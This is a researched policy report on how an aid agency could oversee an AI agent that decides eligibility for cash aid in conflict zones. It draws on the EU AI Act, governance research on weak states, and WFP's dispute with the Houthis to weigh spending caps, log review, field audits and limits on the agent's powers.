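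Even for a charity in Brussels, the deployer duties in Article 26 of the EU AI Act apply only if the agent is high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance. A charity spending private donations would fall outside that wording, while one spending a ministry's grant might or might not be acting on the ministry's behalf. *Recital 58* doesn't resolve this, because it describes people who depend on public authorities for health care, social security and help with housing, which sounds much more like the work of a European welfare office than emergency cash in a war. A lender established in the EU would have less room to argue that its agent isn't high-risk, because the Act also lists credit scoring and does not limit that entry to public authorities.

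Whether the public-assistance entry covers an agent also depends on the agent's design. The European Commission gives examples of systems that fall outside the entry, including one that suggests suitable services and fills in applications, and one that only recommends which official should assess a case. The IRC's advisory agents would probably fall outside it too, but the cash agent could not be excluded on this basis because it decides eligibility itself.

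Even if the agent counted as high-risk, the family would probably have no right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people affected by certain high-risk decisions can obtain a clear explanation from the deployer. But the Act's scope mentions affected persons "located in the Union", and the family is outside it. So the charity could have duties in Europe that the people it serves could not invoke. A European campaign group might complain on their behalf, but it would first have to learn of the refusal, and the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027.

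The American laws have a different purpose and bind the company that develops the model, so the aid agency has no duties under them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it shortens the deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A wrongful refusal does not meet that definition, and all the cash agent's payments in the three districts would take almost 35 years to add up to $1 billion.

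The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could in theory ask how a provider handles complaints from aid programmes abroad, but the reported terms do not require this, and a family refused aid would have no claim if nobody asked.

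Of the four instruments, only the AI Act could plausibly apply to the refusal. It would apply through a charity with a European seat, and only on a disputed reading of one entry in a list. The ministry could do more through its grant agreement by requiring the agency to log every refusal and let an outsider review a sample, wherever the families live and whether or not any law classifies the agent as high-risk.

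The host state can enforce less than its legal powers suggest. Hacker and colleagues are fairly hopeful that ordinary states can regulate deployers, because these are local businesses that local courts can reach. But they assume competent agencies and a competitive market, and district B has neither. They think only a handful of states can enforce their own rules against providers abroad. They suggest that the others work together in international standards bodies, where each country's national body usually has one vote. A coalition could use those votes to have a technical standard address wrongful refusals, though it would still need a strong market such as the EU to make companies comply.

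### Market reputation and Facebook in Myanmar

Reputational pressure influences companies whose customers, investors or donors care how they behave and can find out. De Beers, which sells diamonds as symbols of purity, joined a certification scheme in 2003 after campaigners linked the diamond trade to wars. According to Börzel and colleagues, it was also losing market share to smaller traders and expected certification to keep newcomers out. AngloGold Ashanti, a gold-mining company, became a leader in human-rights commitments after a campaign accused it of complicity with a rebel group in eastern Congo. Comparable mining companies that no campaign had targeted did less.

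A company without a consumer brand can ignore such campaigns. In the 1990s a Cape Town factory that made fibres for tyres polluted the surrounding neighbourhoods. Campaigners tried to shame it and failed, because it sold nothing to consumers. They then lobbied members of parliament and the city, who signalled that the factory would face new rules or general unfriendliness if it did not negotiate. The factory negotiated and gradually cut its pollution. Börzel and colleagues call this invoking state authority. It may work even where the state cannot regulate every company, because the state only has to concentrate on one.

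Facebook in Myanmar is a harder test, because the company had one of the best-known brands in the world and had been warned. Its feed, though not an AI agent, was software a foreign company ran for millions of people whose own state would not protect them. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) reports that researchers and activists had warned the company for years that people were using its platform to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In early 2015 only two of the people reviewing problematic posts spoke Burmese. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

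Facebook's main response came in 2018. In April a US senator asked Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, about Myanmar at a hearing mainly about the privacy of Americans' data. Zuckerberg promised dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers. On 27 August a fact-finding mission set up by the United Nations Human Rights Council reported that the company's response had been "slow and ineffective". The same day Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages linked to the military, including the commander-in-chief's account. Together they had almost 12 million followers. In November Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned and conceded that it had not done enough.

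Facebook acted decisively in Myanmar only when foreign journalists, American senators and UN investigators took up the issue, though local groups had supplied much of the evidence. Users did not force the change by leaving, since for many of them Facebook was most of the internet. Their government did not help, because its army was among the worst offenders. Reputation did matter, because the company cared what those three audiences thought, but states had created two of them, and the company acted about a year too late for the people who had fled.

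An AI agent's refusals of aid would be harder to expose than the posts in Myanmar, which were public, so Reuters could collect more than a thousand of them. Each refusal is a private text message to one family, and someone would have to gather hundreds and compare them with the criteria before a journalist had a story. A well-known model provider would probably respond to such a story, even if it only closed the agency's account, which could stop everyone's payments. The aid agency would care even more because its income depends on donors' trust, but that also gives it a reason to keep quiet about errors it finds itself. A local lender with no foreign customers is in much the same position as the fibre factory.

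### Community pressure

An organisation that works among people often needs their consent, because they can refuse to work for it, block its roads or warn others against it. Börzel also counts pressure from an organisation's peers, such as mining companies that fear one bad operator will damage them all.

Her main example is Shell in Nigeria's Niger Delta. Indigenous communities there accused the oil company of ruining their environment and violating their rights, and joined forces with environmental and human-rights groups abroad. Börzel writes that Shell became "a different company" and fully embraced the norms of corporate social responsibility, but that its compliance in the Delta was still in dispute. The campaign clearly changed Shell's commitments, but it is less clear whether it changed the company's conduct enough.

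Shell had to work where the oil was, which gave the communities leverage over it. They would not have that leverage over a model provider, which has no facilities or staff in district B. The aid agency is somewhere in between. Its local partner needs people's goodwill to register families safely, but the cash agent takes applications by text message, and each task it takes over from a field worker reduces the agency's need for local permission. Remote delivery could therefore weaken the community's leverage just as the agency starts making decisions that are harder to question. The shopkeepers who pay out the mobile money live in the district and are the most exposed to community pressure, although they have no control over who gets paid.

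Communities also have their own politics. In 2003 residents of Luka, in South Africa's platinum belt, objected to a new mine shaft next to their village. Börzel and colleagues found that the mining company, Impala, worked with the traditional authority that governed the area to sideline the protesters. Many of the protesters were young and did not belong to the dominant group. An aid agency that consulted such an authority about its AI agent might sincerely report that the community was content.

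### How much still depends on a working state

Three of these pressures seem to depend on a strong state somewhere. Home-state law requires one. Market reputation requires consumers with money and a free press, which Börzel associates with consolidated democracies. Community pressure, in her 2012 account, works best when foreign governments or international organisations take up the complaint. Only the fear of having no order appears not to depend on a strong state, since she defines it by the absence of a state.

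Elsewhere in the same paper she makes a stronger claim. She writes in the introduction that the incentives "all rely on some form of consolidated statehood", and later repeats that all of them require it, with no exception for the fear of anarchy. Yet in the abstract she writes only that effective and legitimate governance "may" require it. In 2010 Börzel had written that community pressure does not necessarily rely on consolidated statehood. The milder claim fits the evidence better, since a community can close a road without help from a foreign ministry, even if it would probably get more with that help.

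The South African research gives some support to the stronger claim. The carmakers wanted to offer full HIV treatment, but workers who lost their jobs would also lose their medicine, and interrupted treatment can make the virus resistant to drugs. Fear of anarchy had led the companies to act, but they could not provide full treatment unless the state's clinics took over those patients. Börzel and colleagues accept that this partly contradicts their argument about that fear.

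Börzel does not think the paradox is hopeless, because a foreign state may be able to compel where the host state cannot. The agent's foreign connections therefore matter to an overseer. The cash agent has a foreign funder, a hosted model, and an agency that needs to satisfy its donors. A local lender that runs an open-weight model on its own server, with its own capital and no well-known brand, has no such connections. If the host state cannot regulate the lender either, its borrowers can rely only on each other and on whatever leverage the lender's neighbours have over it, and an overseer who started with well-known organisations would reach them last.

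The evidence is also thinnest for such firms. The handbook chapter *Business* notes that most research covers multinationals with headquarters in consolidated democracies, and concludes that companies are most likely to provide public services beyond their own needs where those services are least needed. *Effective Governance Under Anarchy* (Börzel and Risse, 2021) later drew on more than a decade of research in Latin America, the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, and also covered armed groups, religious leaders and community organisations. None of this research studied how a small lender treats the people its software turns down.

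A state that is too weak to compel may still be able to obstruct. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, two mining companies wanted to give human-rights training to the police they worked with, and the authorities refused because they saw it as a threat to their sovereignty. Börzel and colleagues also describe a health department in East London that agreed to look after a carmaker's former employees only if the company gave the department's own staff places in its HIV programme that it had offered to poor people from nearby townships. Officials who cannot audit the cash agent might still deny an auditor a visa or ask for their relatives to be added to the list.

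### Whose priorities

Pressure from abroad may reflect foreign priorities. A European regulator would probably ask about logs, privacy notices and the training of overseers. Families in district B might care more about how long they wait, or whether the commander's cousins are on the list. Börzel warns that outside pressure can weaken local pressure by turning civil-society groups into contractors for foreign programmes. A group that used to organise protests might write quarterly reports instead. Weak governments can also blame outsiders for problems they should be dealing with themselves.

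This objection is strong against foreign rules for local organisations but weaker against home-state rules for the aid agency or the provider, because both organisations are already foreign. The agency chose its criteria in an office abroad, and engineers in another country trained the model. If their home governments did not regulate them, they would still bring foreign priorities, but without that check. The home state could sensibly require its organisations to keep records and answer complaints, while people in the district have a large say in what counts as a bad decision.

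It would not always be easy to know who speaks for the district. Between 2001 and early 2003 a Japanese carmaker in Durban, with the city, the university and the chamber of commerce, prepared a programme to prevent and treat HIV with money from an international fund. South Africa's national government, which publicly denied that HIV causes AIDS, demanded control of the budget and content just before the programme was due to start, and the partners withdrew. Hönke and Thauer compare this with a similar but more successful effort by Mercedes-Benz in East London in 2006, after the government had begun to change its position. They conclude that outsiders' programmes fail if the local bodies they depend on reject the ideas behind them. The outsiders in Durban failed even though they had the science right. But the national government did not share the patients' priorities. The health minister was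 recommending garlic, lemon juice and beetroot, while most people in the townships had almost no access to treatment.

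## Choosing oversight tasks the place can support

Krasner and Risse developed a theory to explain why outsiders can vaccinate children during a war but rarely build a working state. They drew on failures like the one in Durban and on projects that worked in much harder places. The same reasoning can help an overseer decide which checks on an AI agent are worth attempting in a given district.

### Acceptance, complexity and institutions

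The first step in the theory's short decision procedure is to check legitimacy, meaning whether the people whose cooperation a project needs accept the organisation that runs it. If they don't, Krasner and Risse expect the project to fail, however simple or well funded it is. A vaccination campaign needs parents' acceptance, for example, while reform of a finance ministry depends more on that of national politicians. People may accept outsiders because they had a say in the project (input legitimacy) or because they value what it delivers (output legitimacy). A project that a government has agreed to by contract therefore starts with an advantage over one that outsiders impose.

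If people accept the project, the next consideration is the task's complexity, which Krasner and Risse measure by the number of separate interventions it requires and the number of organisations that someone has to coordinate. Smallpox vaccination is their simplest case, with one intervention by one organisation. Tuberculosis treatment is harder because patients must take medicine for a long time, but a single provider can still manage it. The reconstruction of Afghanistan and Iraq was the most complex, with agencies from many countries trying to train officials, build courts, fight drug trafficking and fund an army and a police force at the same time. A simple task that people accept can succeed with modest funding and a loose organisation.

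A complex task also needs strong institutions, which for Krasner and Risse means enough money, precise rules about who decides and who owes what, monitoring (preferably independent), and room to adapt to local conditions. The host state does not have to supply all this, because outsiders can bring it with them or write it into a contract. But it is expensive. The Australian-led mission that, with the government's agreement, took over policing, courts and finance in the Solomon Islands received about a billion Australian dollars in its first six years.

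All three factors are matters of degree, and Krasner and Risse give no thresholds. An aid agency can use their procedure to judge whether one task is harder than another, but not to determine how many organisations are too many.

### What the theory rests on

*Taking the State (Back) Out?* (Lee, Walter-Drop and Wiesel, 2014) compared six kinds of service in more than 150 countries and found little evidence of a consistent link between statehood and service delivery. When Krasner and Risse plot the results, the link is visible only at the extremes, where consolidated states provide most services and failed states provide few. In the wide middle, some countries do well and others badly, and neither democracy nor income per person explains the difference. This is a good reason not to rule out a place merely because its government is weak.

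This evidence is a weaker reason for optimism about oversight. The data cover services such as health care, education and security, but don't measure how well an auditor could work in each country. The statehood scores are also national, and *Measuring Statehood on a Sub-National Level* (Heucher, Linke-Behrens and Schettler, 2017) points out that nobody yet knows how statehood relates to services at the local level, where an overseer has to work. Health is also one of the services on which failed states score worst, even though the theory's main examples of success are health projects in failed states. Both can be true, because a narrow task can succeed where people are poorly served overall. A charity can hand out bednets efficiently in a country where most people never see a doctor.

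The best-known of those health projects were in Somalia. *External Actors and the Provision of Public Health Services in Somalia* (Schaeferhoff, 2014) compared work on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS in the country's three regions. Malaria prevention and tuberculosis control worked in all three, including the war-torn South-Central region. The HIV/AIDS project failed in Puntland and South-Central and achieved substantial results only in Somaliland, where the state had more capacity.

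Legitimacy varied along with state capacity in this comparison, which is otherwise close to an experiment because easy and hard tasks were tried under the same three sets of conditions. Krasner and Risse write that HIV treatment had no chance in Puntland and south-eastern Somalia because important politicians and the population thought it wrong to engage with the disease at all. Somaliland's government was willing to endorse the work. In a summary for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers, they explain the same pattern by state capacity and do not mention the rejection. If people rejected the HIV project outright, by Krasner and Risse's own procedure it had failed before its complexity could matter. Somalia is therefore good evidence that simple tasks can succeed almost anywhere, but much weaker evidence that complex ones fail for lack of institutions.

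The failure in Puntland also conflicts with the claim by Risse and Stollenwerk that both Puntland and Somaliland are successes for community trust. They cite Schaeferhoff's research, but his article supports only the Somaliland example.

Krasner and Risse treat the tuberculosis project as fairly simple because one provider can give the treatment. But *Negotiating health in a fragile state* (Claxton, Rusagara and Oloo, 2010) describes a negotiation between governments, civil society and international organisations, and credits its success largely to a flexible process in which all of them took part. Giving the pills was simple once they had agreed. Anyone who uses the theory to plan should count the bodies whose permission a task needs as well as those that carry it out.

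*Transnational Partnerships* (Beisheim, Liese and colleagues, 2014) offers better evidence on complex tasks, from ten water, sanitation and food projects in Bangladesh, India and Kenya. The partnerships that handled complex work best had local acceptance and well-designed projects, with money to build local skills, adequate monitoring and plans that suited local needs. Projects without acceptance were prone to fail. But the ten projects belonged to only two partnerships, so some other difference between the two could explain part of the result. A book from the same research, also called *Transnational Partnerships*, compares 45 projects, but from only four partnerships.

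*Aid and Institution-Building in Fragile States*, a working paper on the Somali-inhabited parts of the Horn of Africa, reports that two decades of institution-building in Somalia mostly failed. The aid that worked best there supported local arrangements that people saw as their own and that met an urgent need.

Krasner and Risse say that they do not have a complete, tested theory. The later book by Börzel and Risse uses institutions, legitimacy and social trust to explain good governance where the state is weak. Complexity is no longer one of the three main factors, even though it is the part of the theory most useful for ranking oversight tasks.

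### Does success prove legitimacy?

A sceptic could say that the claim about legitimacy is true by definition. If researchers infer from a project's success that people accepted it, and from a project's failure that they didn't, no case could count against the theory. Output legitimacy makes this problem worse, since good results are supposed to produce acceptance.

Krasner and Risse argue that before a project starts, people may accept outsiders because they expect good results or trust the outsiders' knowledge or moral authority. Later, if early results meet expectations, acceptance grows and makes the next stage easier. In both cases, acceptance comes before the success it helps to explain.

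The logic is sound, but it depends on someone having measured acceptance at the time. Many people asked about a successful project five years later will remember welcoming it, even if they didn't. A small number of cases, mostly studied afterwards, can't rule out this error.

An overseer can do better by asking people before the agent launches. Suppose the aid agency in the cash example wants to send auditors to all three districts. Interviewers with no connection to the agency could first ask 200 households in each district whether they would speak openly to such an auditor. If 170 say yes in district A and only 35 in district B, the agency learns of a difference in willingness that it could not have inferred from later results. It should record the numbers before the launch so that nobody can later claim the people of B had been willing all along. The survey would need care, because frightened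 people may not tell an interviewer that they are frightened.

### Ranking the oversight tasks

Krasner and Risse wrote about vaccines and police missions, so applying their definition of complexity to an AI agent is an inference. The table below applies it to six oversight tasks in the cash example, ordered from simplest to most complex. It counts the bodies that would have to give permission as well as those that would do the work.

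| Task | Steps | Bodies that must cooperate | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider switch-off | One action | The provider | All harm until somebody alerts the provider |
| Spending cap | One setting, changed when the budget changes | The agency and the mobile-money company | Wrongful refusals, and payments to the wrong families within the cap |
| Test before launch | One round of sample cases, repeated when the agent changes | The agency and the local partners who know what the right answers are | Problems that arise only in real use |
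| Continuous log review | Checks for as long as the agent runs | The agency, and any outside company that holds the records | Families who never reached the agent, and false information that looks normal |
| Recurring field audit | Access, travel, sampling and interviews, every time | The auditor, the agency, the local partners and whoever controls each district | Harm in places the auditor cannot reach |
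| Compensation scheme | A claim, evidence, a decision and a payment for every family, and perhaps an appeal | The agency, the funder, the local partners, an independent decision-maker, the mobile-money company and the local authorities | Families who do not know that they can claim, or dare not |

Neighbouring rows could swap places. For example, a careful test in three languages might take more work than setting a cap. The large gap is between the first four tasks and the last two, because a field audit and a compensation scheme need many bodies to cooperate inside the districts.

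Log review goes on for a long time, but one organisation can do most of it. The agent makes 40,000 eligibility decisions a month. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take 2,000 hours, or about twelve people working full time. A random sample of 400 would take 20 hours. The sample would miss rare errors, but the agency could keep it up for years.

Whether a task has to be repeated matters even more where control of the territory changes. Risse (2012), in *Governance Configurations in Areas of Limited Statehood*, notes that statehood can be limited in time as well as in space. In district C, where the front line moves, the agency might have one calm month in which its partner can collect realistic test cases. That is enough for a single test, but a quarterly audit needs a calm period every quarter.

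Legitimacy also matters more for some tasks than for others. The mobile-money company can apply a spending cap without asking anyone in district B, so the cap works even if people there dislike the aid agency. An interviewer trying to learn why a family went without money depends entirely on that family's willingness to talk. So the tasks at the top of the table can go ahead even where people distrust the overseer, although the cash programme still needs enough acceptance to operate. If families think the auditor reports to the army, better forms and a bigger budget won't help, and the agency would do better to find another auditor or drop the audit.

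Counting the organisations involved treats them all alike, though five cooperative ones may be less trouble than one commander who refuses to let the auditor past a checkpoint. The count is a first estimate, and someone who knows the district should correct it.

More seriously, the simple tasks are biased towards preventing wrongful payments rather than wrongful refusals. A cap stops the agent from spending too much and a switch-off stops it from doing anything, but neither would help a family it had wrongly refused. A test before launch might catch some causes of wrongful refusals, and log review might catch a misread birth date. Only somebody who goes and asks, or a scheme that lets families claim, can find the household that gave up after an unanswered text message. The agency already has a stronger incentive to prevent wrongful payments, and picking only the easiest checks would make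 the imbalance worse.

For a complex and important task, the agency would have to pay for strong institutions or reduce the number of steps and bodies involved. A compensation scheme might become manageable if it paid a fixed amount for only one kind of error, such as a missed payment that the mobile-money company's records can confirm. The agency would then not need to investigate each family's circumstances again. But families who should have qualified and never did would get nothing, and they may be worse off than the families who are compensated.

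### Designing the agent so that it needs less checking

The agency can also simplify oversight by changing what the agent is allowed to do. Krasner and Risse observe that projects with a narrow aim are less complex than attempts to rebuild a whole state, and the same should hold for agents.

One option is to let the agent approve households but never refuse them. Suppose its monthly recheck flags 2,000 of the 40,000 households as apparently no longer eligible. At present it would drop them. Under the new rule it would keep paying them and send their files to staff, and only staff could end the payments. At 15 minutes per file, reviewing them would take 500 hours a month, or the work of about three full-time employees.

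The rule would also cost some money. If half of the flagged households had become ineligible and staff needed a month to reach them, the agency would pay $60,000 to ineligible households, or 2.5 percent of the monthly budget. But the other 1,000 households, which were still eligible, would each keep $60 that the old rule would have taken from them. An aid agency can absorb a $60,000 loss far more easily than those families can.

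New applicants would gain less. They are not receiving anything yet, so an agent that passes an unclear application to a person leaves the family waiting, and a long enough wait amounts to a refusal. The agency could set a deadline, after which it pays provisionally until someone decides. An overseer could then easily check whether any application has been pending past the deadline. With a fixed budget, though, each provisional payment to a family that does not qualify could later leave less for one that does.

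Spending caps can be narrower as well. Separate caps of $1.2 million for district A and $600,000 each for B and C would prevent the agent from paying C's whole share to people in A, which a single cap of $2.4 million would allow. If the mobile-money company also allowed only one $60 payment per registered number each month, the agent could not pay the same number twice in a month.

The most drastic simplification is to remove the eligibility decision. Bednets and childhood vaccines are easy to distribute partly because nobody has to work out in detail who deserves them. If 12,000 households live in district B and 10,000 meet the criteria, paying all 12,000 would cost another $120,000 a month, a fifth more than the district's present budget. The agent could no longer wrongly judge a family ineligible, but someone would still have to establish who lives in the district.

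### How far limits can replace supervision

A hard limit can replace some supervision. If the mobile-money company rejects any payment above $60, nobody needs to read 40,000 payment instructions to see whether the agent sent $600 by mistake. The overseer still has to check occasionally that the limit is in place, because settings can change by mistake, as they did in Penda Health's trial in Nairobi. A limit that the payment company enforces is also safer than one written into the agent's instructions, because the company will reject a payment above the limit even if the agent misapplies its instructions.

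Taking away the agent's power to act prevents less harm than one might expect. Penda's tool could only advise, yet when physicians reviewed an early version, more than half of the harmful recommendations they found had ended up in the final notes. Staff may similarly tend to agree when the agent marks a file as probably ineligible, particularly with 1,999 others waiting. The rule against automatic refusals would then prevent few wrongful refusals, because staff would make most of them instead. Someone would still need to supervise by comparing the staff's decisions with the agent's suggestions, though for far fewer files.

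Some limits also create a need for new checks. An agent that can approve but not refuse is an attractive target for fraud. If a commander in district B had his men register 500 invented households with plausible details, the agent would approve them all, and the payments would come to $30,000 a month. The district cap would limit the total loss, but the invented households would take places from real ones. Somebody would have to visit the villages to find out which households exist. Preventing the agent from refusing would therefore make wrongful refusals easier to control but leave the agency more dependent on the field audit, one of the hardest tasks in the table.

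Limits on the agent's powers cannot help people it has no information about. For example, a widow without a phone will not appear in the logs or the queue, and overseers will not discover her absence by capping what the agent can do.

As the agency narrows the agent's powers, service eventually gets so much worse that the agent is hardly worth having. If a very cautious agency had the agent pass 30 percent of cases to staff, they would have 12,000 files to read every month, which would take about nineteen people. Delay may be acceptable for a training grant, but it could be disastrous for food money for people who have fled their homes. The agency should compare the harm a limit prevents with the harm the delay causes. The harm from delay is easy to leave out because no error message records it.

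Limits also give power to whoever can change them. The mobile-money company needs its government licence, so a ministry that wanted to starve district B could press the company to lower that district's cap from $600,000 to zero. This would be quicker than freezing 10,000 accounts, and it might look like a technical fault for several days. The agency's contract could require the company to notify both the agency and the foreign funder before any cap changes. This would not stop the ministry, but it would make it harder to cut off the district secretly.

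## Working with armed, contested or distrusted authorities

The ministry could cut off district B through the mobile-money company, and the armed group could do so by closing the shops. An aid agency that wants proper oversight of its cash agent therefore has to decide how much information and how much say to give each of them. It would face the same decision under a disputed government, or a recognised one whose police persecute part of the population.

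The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) estimates that 204 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest. In its survey of such groups, the ICRC (2025) counted 92 that fully controlled territory and 138 that contested it. About four in five of these had done so for at least four years, so an agency that waited for the government to return might wait for years.

### Inform, ask, share or exclude

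The least an agency can do is tell the authority that an AI agent exists, what it decides and whom to call about it. This takes little effort and makes it less likely that a commander discovers a foreign system texting people in his district and assumes it is spying. To stay neutral, the agency would have to tell both sides of the front line the same things.

Asking for consent goes further, because the agency doesn't start until the authority agrees. The best reason to ask is staff safety. People who register families or check payments in district B have to pass the armed group's checkpoints, and the ICRC warns that in contested areas each side brands civilians as collaborators and takes brutal reprisals. But an authority that can refuse can also set conditions, such as places on the list or a local partner of its choosing. It can also withdraw consent later, when the agency already has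 people and records in the district.

Shared oversight gives the authority a role, perhaps a seat on a complaints panel or a monthly report. The authority may know the district well, and it can order its men to let an auditor through. But it could also learn who the families are, which would be dangerous. The agency could share the eligibility criteria and the monthly totals of applications, refusals and payments, but withhold the names. It would also have to leave out totals for very small places, since a figure for a hamlet with three displaced families could identify them almost as easily as a list of names.

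Excluding an authority from oversight makes sense when it is hunting the people the agent serves. An agency could hardly have asked the Philippine police under Duterte to supervise a welfare agent for people the police were targeting. But secrecy increases suspicion, and it rarely lasts where the authority controls the roads and phone masts.

Governments often object that any dealings with an armed group confer recognition. Article 3, shared by all four Geneva Conventions, addresses the legal part of this objection. It allows an impartial humanitarian body to offer its services to every party to a civil war, and provides that applying the article does not change any party's legal status. A commander can still publish a photograph of the signing ceremony to claim recognition.

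Counterterrorism law is a more practical obstacle. On 19 January 2021 the United States listed the Houthis, the armed movement that rules northern Yemen, as a foreign terrorist organisation. WFP (2021) describes the licences the US government issued to keep aid work and trade in food and medicine legal. The Biden administration cancelled the listing within a month, and the Trump administration restored it in March 2025. American law makes it a crime to knowingly give a listed group training, expert advice or other services, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that this includes training in peaceful uses of international law. Telling such a group that an agent exists is probably legal, but teaching its officials to read the agent's logs might not be. The UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes in December 2022, but this does not override national criminal law.

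An agency can choose different options for different parts of the programme. It could tell both sides that the agent exists, ask for consent before sending auditors, share totals, and withhold names from everyone. How well this works depends on the kind of authority involved.

### When armed groups answer to civilians

Librea and Zama are pseudonyms for two villages in the Colombian Andes, less than two kilometres apart. FARC guerrillas controlled the area for about twelve years. In Librea they settled every dispute, managed divorces and inheritances, and decided who had to leave. In Zama they made some rules, but the peasant leaders went on judging disputes and running the village's affairs. Arjona's *Rebelocracy* attributes such differences to how far ahead the armed group is planning and how good the local institutions were before it came, especially those for settling disputes.

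An armed group that cares mainly about the present, because a rival is closing in or its own discipline is failing, produces disorder, and civilians can't tell what will happen to them. A group that thinks longer term wants to rule as widely as it can, which Arjona calls rebelocracy. Where people have effective institutions they consider legitimate, they could resist together, so the group settles for more limited rule, which Arjona calls aliocracy, or rule by others. The evidence comes from surveys, interviews and local histories covering 74 communities in Colombia.

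By inference, an agency in district B should find out who settled the last land dispute. If it was a village council that people respect, the council may be able to hear complaints about the cash agent without the commander taking over. If it was the commander, he would probably control a complaints panel of villagers too. In district C, where both sides are fighting for control, Arjona's theory predicts that they will focus on the short term, so a promise from either side of safe passage next quarter would be worth little.

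A community's earlier experience of the state also matters, as *Gone with the rebels* notes, citing the political scientist Zachariah Mampilly. People who are used to schools and clinics expect them from their new rulers. Mampilly found that the Sri Lankan government kept paying teachers and health workers in areas that the Tamil Tigers controlled, and that the Tigers supervised much of their work. Two enemies can thus share the running of a service without recognising each other, at least when both would lose support if it stopped.

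Civilians seem to notice how armed groups behave. In *Out-Competing Rivals*, De Bruin, Levy and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 2,400 people in 54 Colombian municipalities with several competing groups to compare hypothetical ones. Respondents judged a group less negatively if it respected community norms, involved local leaders, provided services or limited its violence. A less negative judgment does not amount to approval, and the experiment measured what civilians prefer, not whether groups meet those preferences. Arjona's work suggests that competition may make groups less likely to meet them, because it leads groups to plan for the shorter term.

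### The World Food Programme and the Houthis

The longest dispute over control of an aid register began before AI agents existed. The Houthis seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and came to rule most of the north, while the internationally recognised government kept much of the south. By 2019 WFP was feeding more than ten million people a month across the country. In December 2018 it discovered that a local partner connected to the Houthi authorities was systematically diverting food. It then pressed harder for a biometric register, which identifies people by their irises, fingerprints or faces. Government-held areas already used one.

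*Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (El Yaakoubi and Barrington, 2019) describes both sides' positions. In early April 2019, according to people familiar with the talks, Houthi leaders asked WFP to stop registering people after they realised the new system bypassed Sanaa's supervision. They wanted the Social Welfare Fund, a Sanaa-based agency, to run it. Mohammed Ali al-Houthi, a senior leader, said that WFP was breaking Yemeni law by insisting on control of the data, and that it had turned down alternatives such as ration cards or cash. He also pointed out that WFP took money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were leading the war against the Houthis. WFP replied that its funders did not affect its independence and that it needed to verify for itself that food reached hungry people.

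The Houthis also alleged that WFP might be a front for intelligence work. Clausen and Martins (2021), in *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen*, write that WFP's partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that also works for intelligence agencies, gave this some credence. They warn that Yemenis could die if personal data leaked, but also if food were badly distributed. WFP and the Houthis were both demanding control of the same list, and each had a fair reason to distrust the other with it. The Houthis' case was weaker because the system they proposed to supervise was meant to stop a partner linked to them from stealing.

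In June 2019 WFP suspended food aid in Sanaa city. According to WFP's *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen*, the suspension affected 850,000 people, and WFP promised to keep feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing mothers. WFP and the Houthis reached an agreement that August. Citizen Digital's *WFP to resume food aid to Yemenis in Houthi-controlled area* reported that WFP had written guarantees from the Houthis and expected to start registering nine million people the following week.

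The National's *WFP Yemen's new chapter as Houthis accept aid safeguards* reports that WFP's director, David Beasley, announced a biometric registration pilot for 150,000 people to the UN Security Council in November 2020. Biometric Update's *Report weights transparency and privacy of biometrics for Yemen humanitarian aid* describes a compromise in which the biometric devices worked offline and the data stayed in Yemen. By the end of January 2021, WFP had registered about 1,680 people in Sanaa, just over 1 percent of the pilot's target. In government-controlled areas, it had registered more than 1.6 million of a planned 4.25 million.

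The beneficiary lists, last updated in 2018, became steadily less accurate. Some households stayed on them for years without having to show that they still qualified, while people who had just fled the front lines often got only one emergency ration. According to an independent evaluation for WFP (2025), the agency paused general food aid in the north in late 2023 because it was short of money and still had no agreement on whom to feed. That December the Houthis agreed in principle to cut the number of recipients from 9.5 million to 6.5 million. After several more months of talks, a pilot began in three districts in April 2024. It used national identity documents, ten criteria for including a household and nine for excluding one, and it added safeguards for personal data.

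The pilot succeeded, and food aid to those districts resumed in mid-2024. CERF, the UN's emergency fund, reports that its money helped WFP feed more than one million people in the north later that year. However, the evaluators saw a flaw in the method. To prevent false claims, every member of a family had to come to the registration desk. Because the authorities restricted women's movement, this rule might exclude households headed by women with no male relatives, who were among the people most in need.

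Using ordinary identity documents probably helped the pilot succeed where iris scans had failed, since a foreign agency's database of irises is much easier to portray as espionage. But the pilot was also small, and it came after months without food aid and a fall in funding that left both sides with fewer choices. We can't tell from one case how much each of these factors mattered.

WFP planned to extend the method to 70 districts but was unable to. The Houthis seized 13 UN staff in a wave of raids in June 2024. From 31 August 2025 they detained many more, entered UN offices and carried out what a WFP statement called "coerced actions against national staff". WFP suspended its work in the north, and DW reported that it ended the contracts of all 365 of its remaining staff there in January 2026. According to Newsday, the Houthi areas accounted for around 70 percent of the country's humanitarian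 needs. In a later update, WFP said that all UN activities in those areas were still suspended and that 38 WFP staff were in detention.

Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026) reports the death of Mohammad el Shami, the second UN employee to die in Houthi detention. His family learned of his death about a month later. The Houthis still held around 70 UN personnel at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026). *World Food Programme ramps up response in Yemen as hunger fears escalate* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that Houthi fighters seized the Red Sea coast in September and drove more than 120,000 people from their homes.

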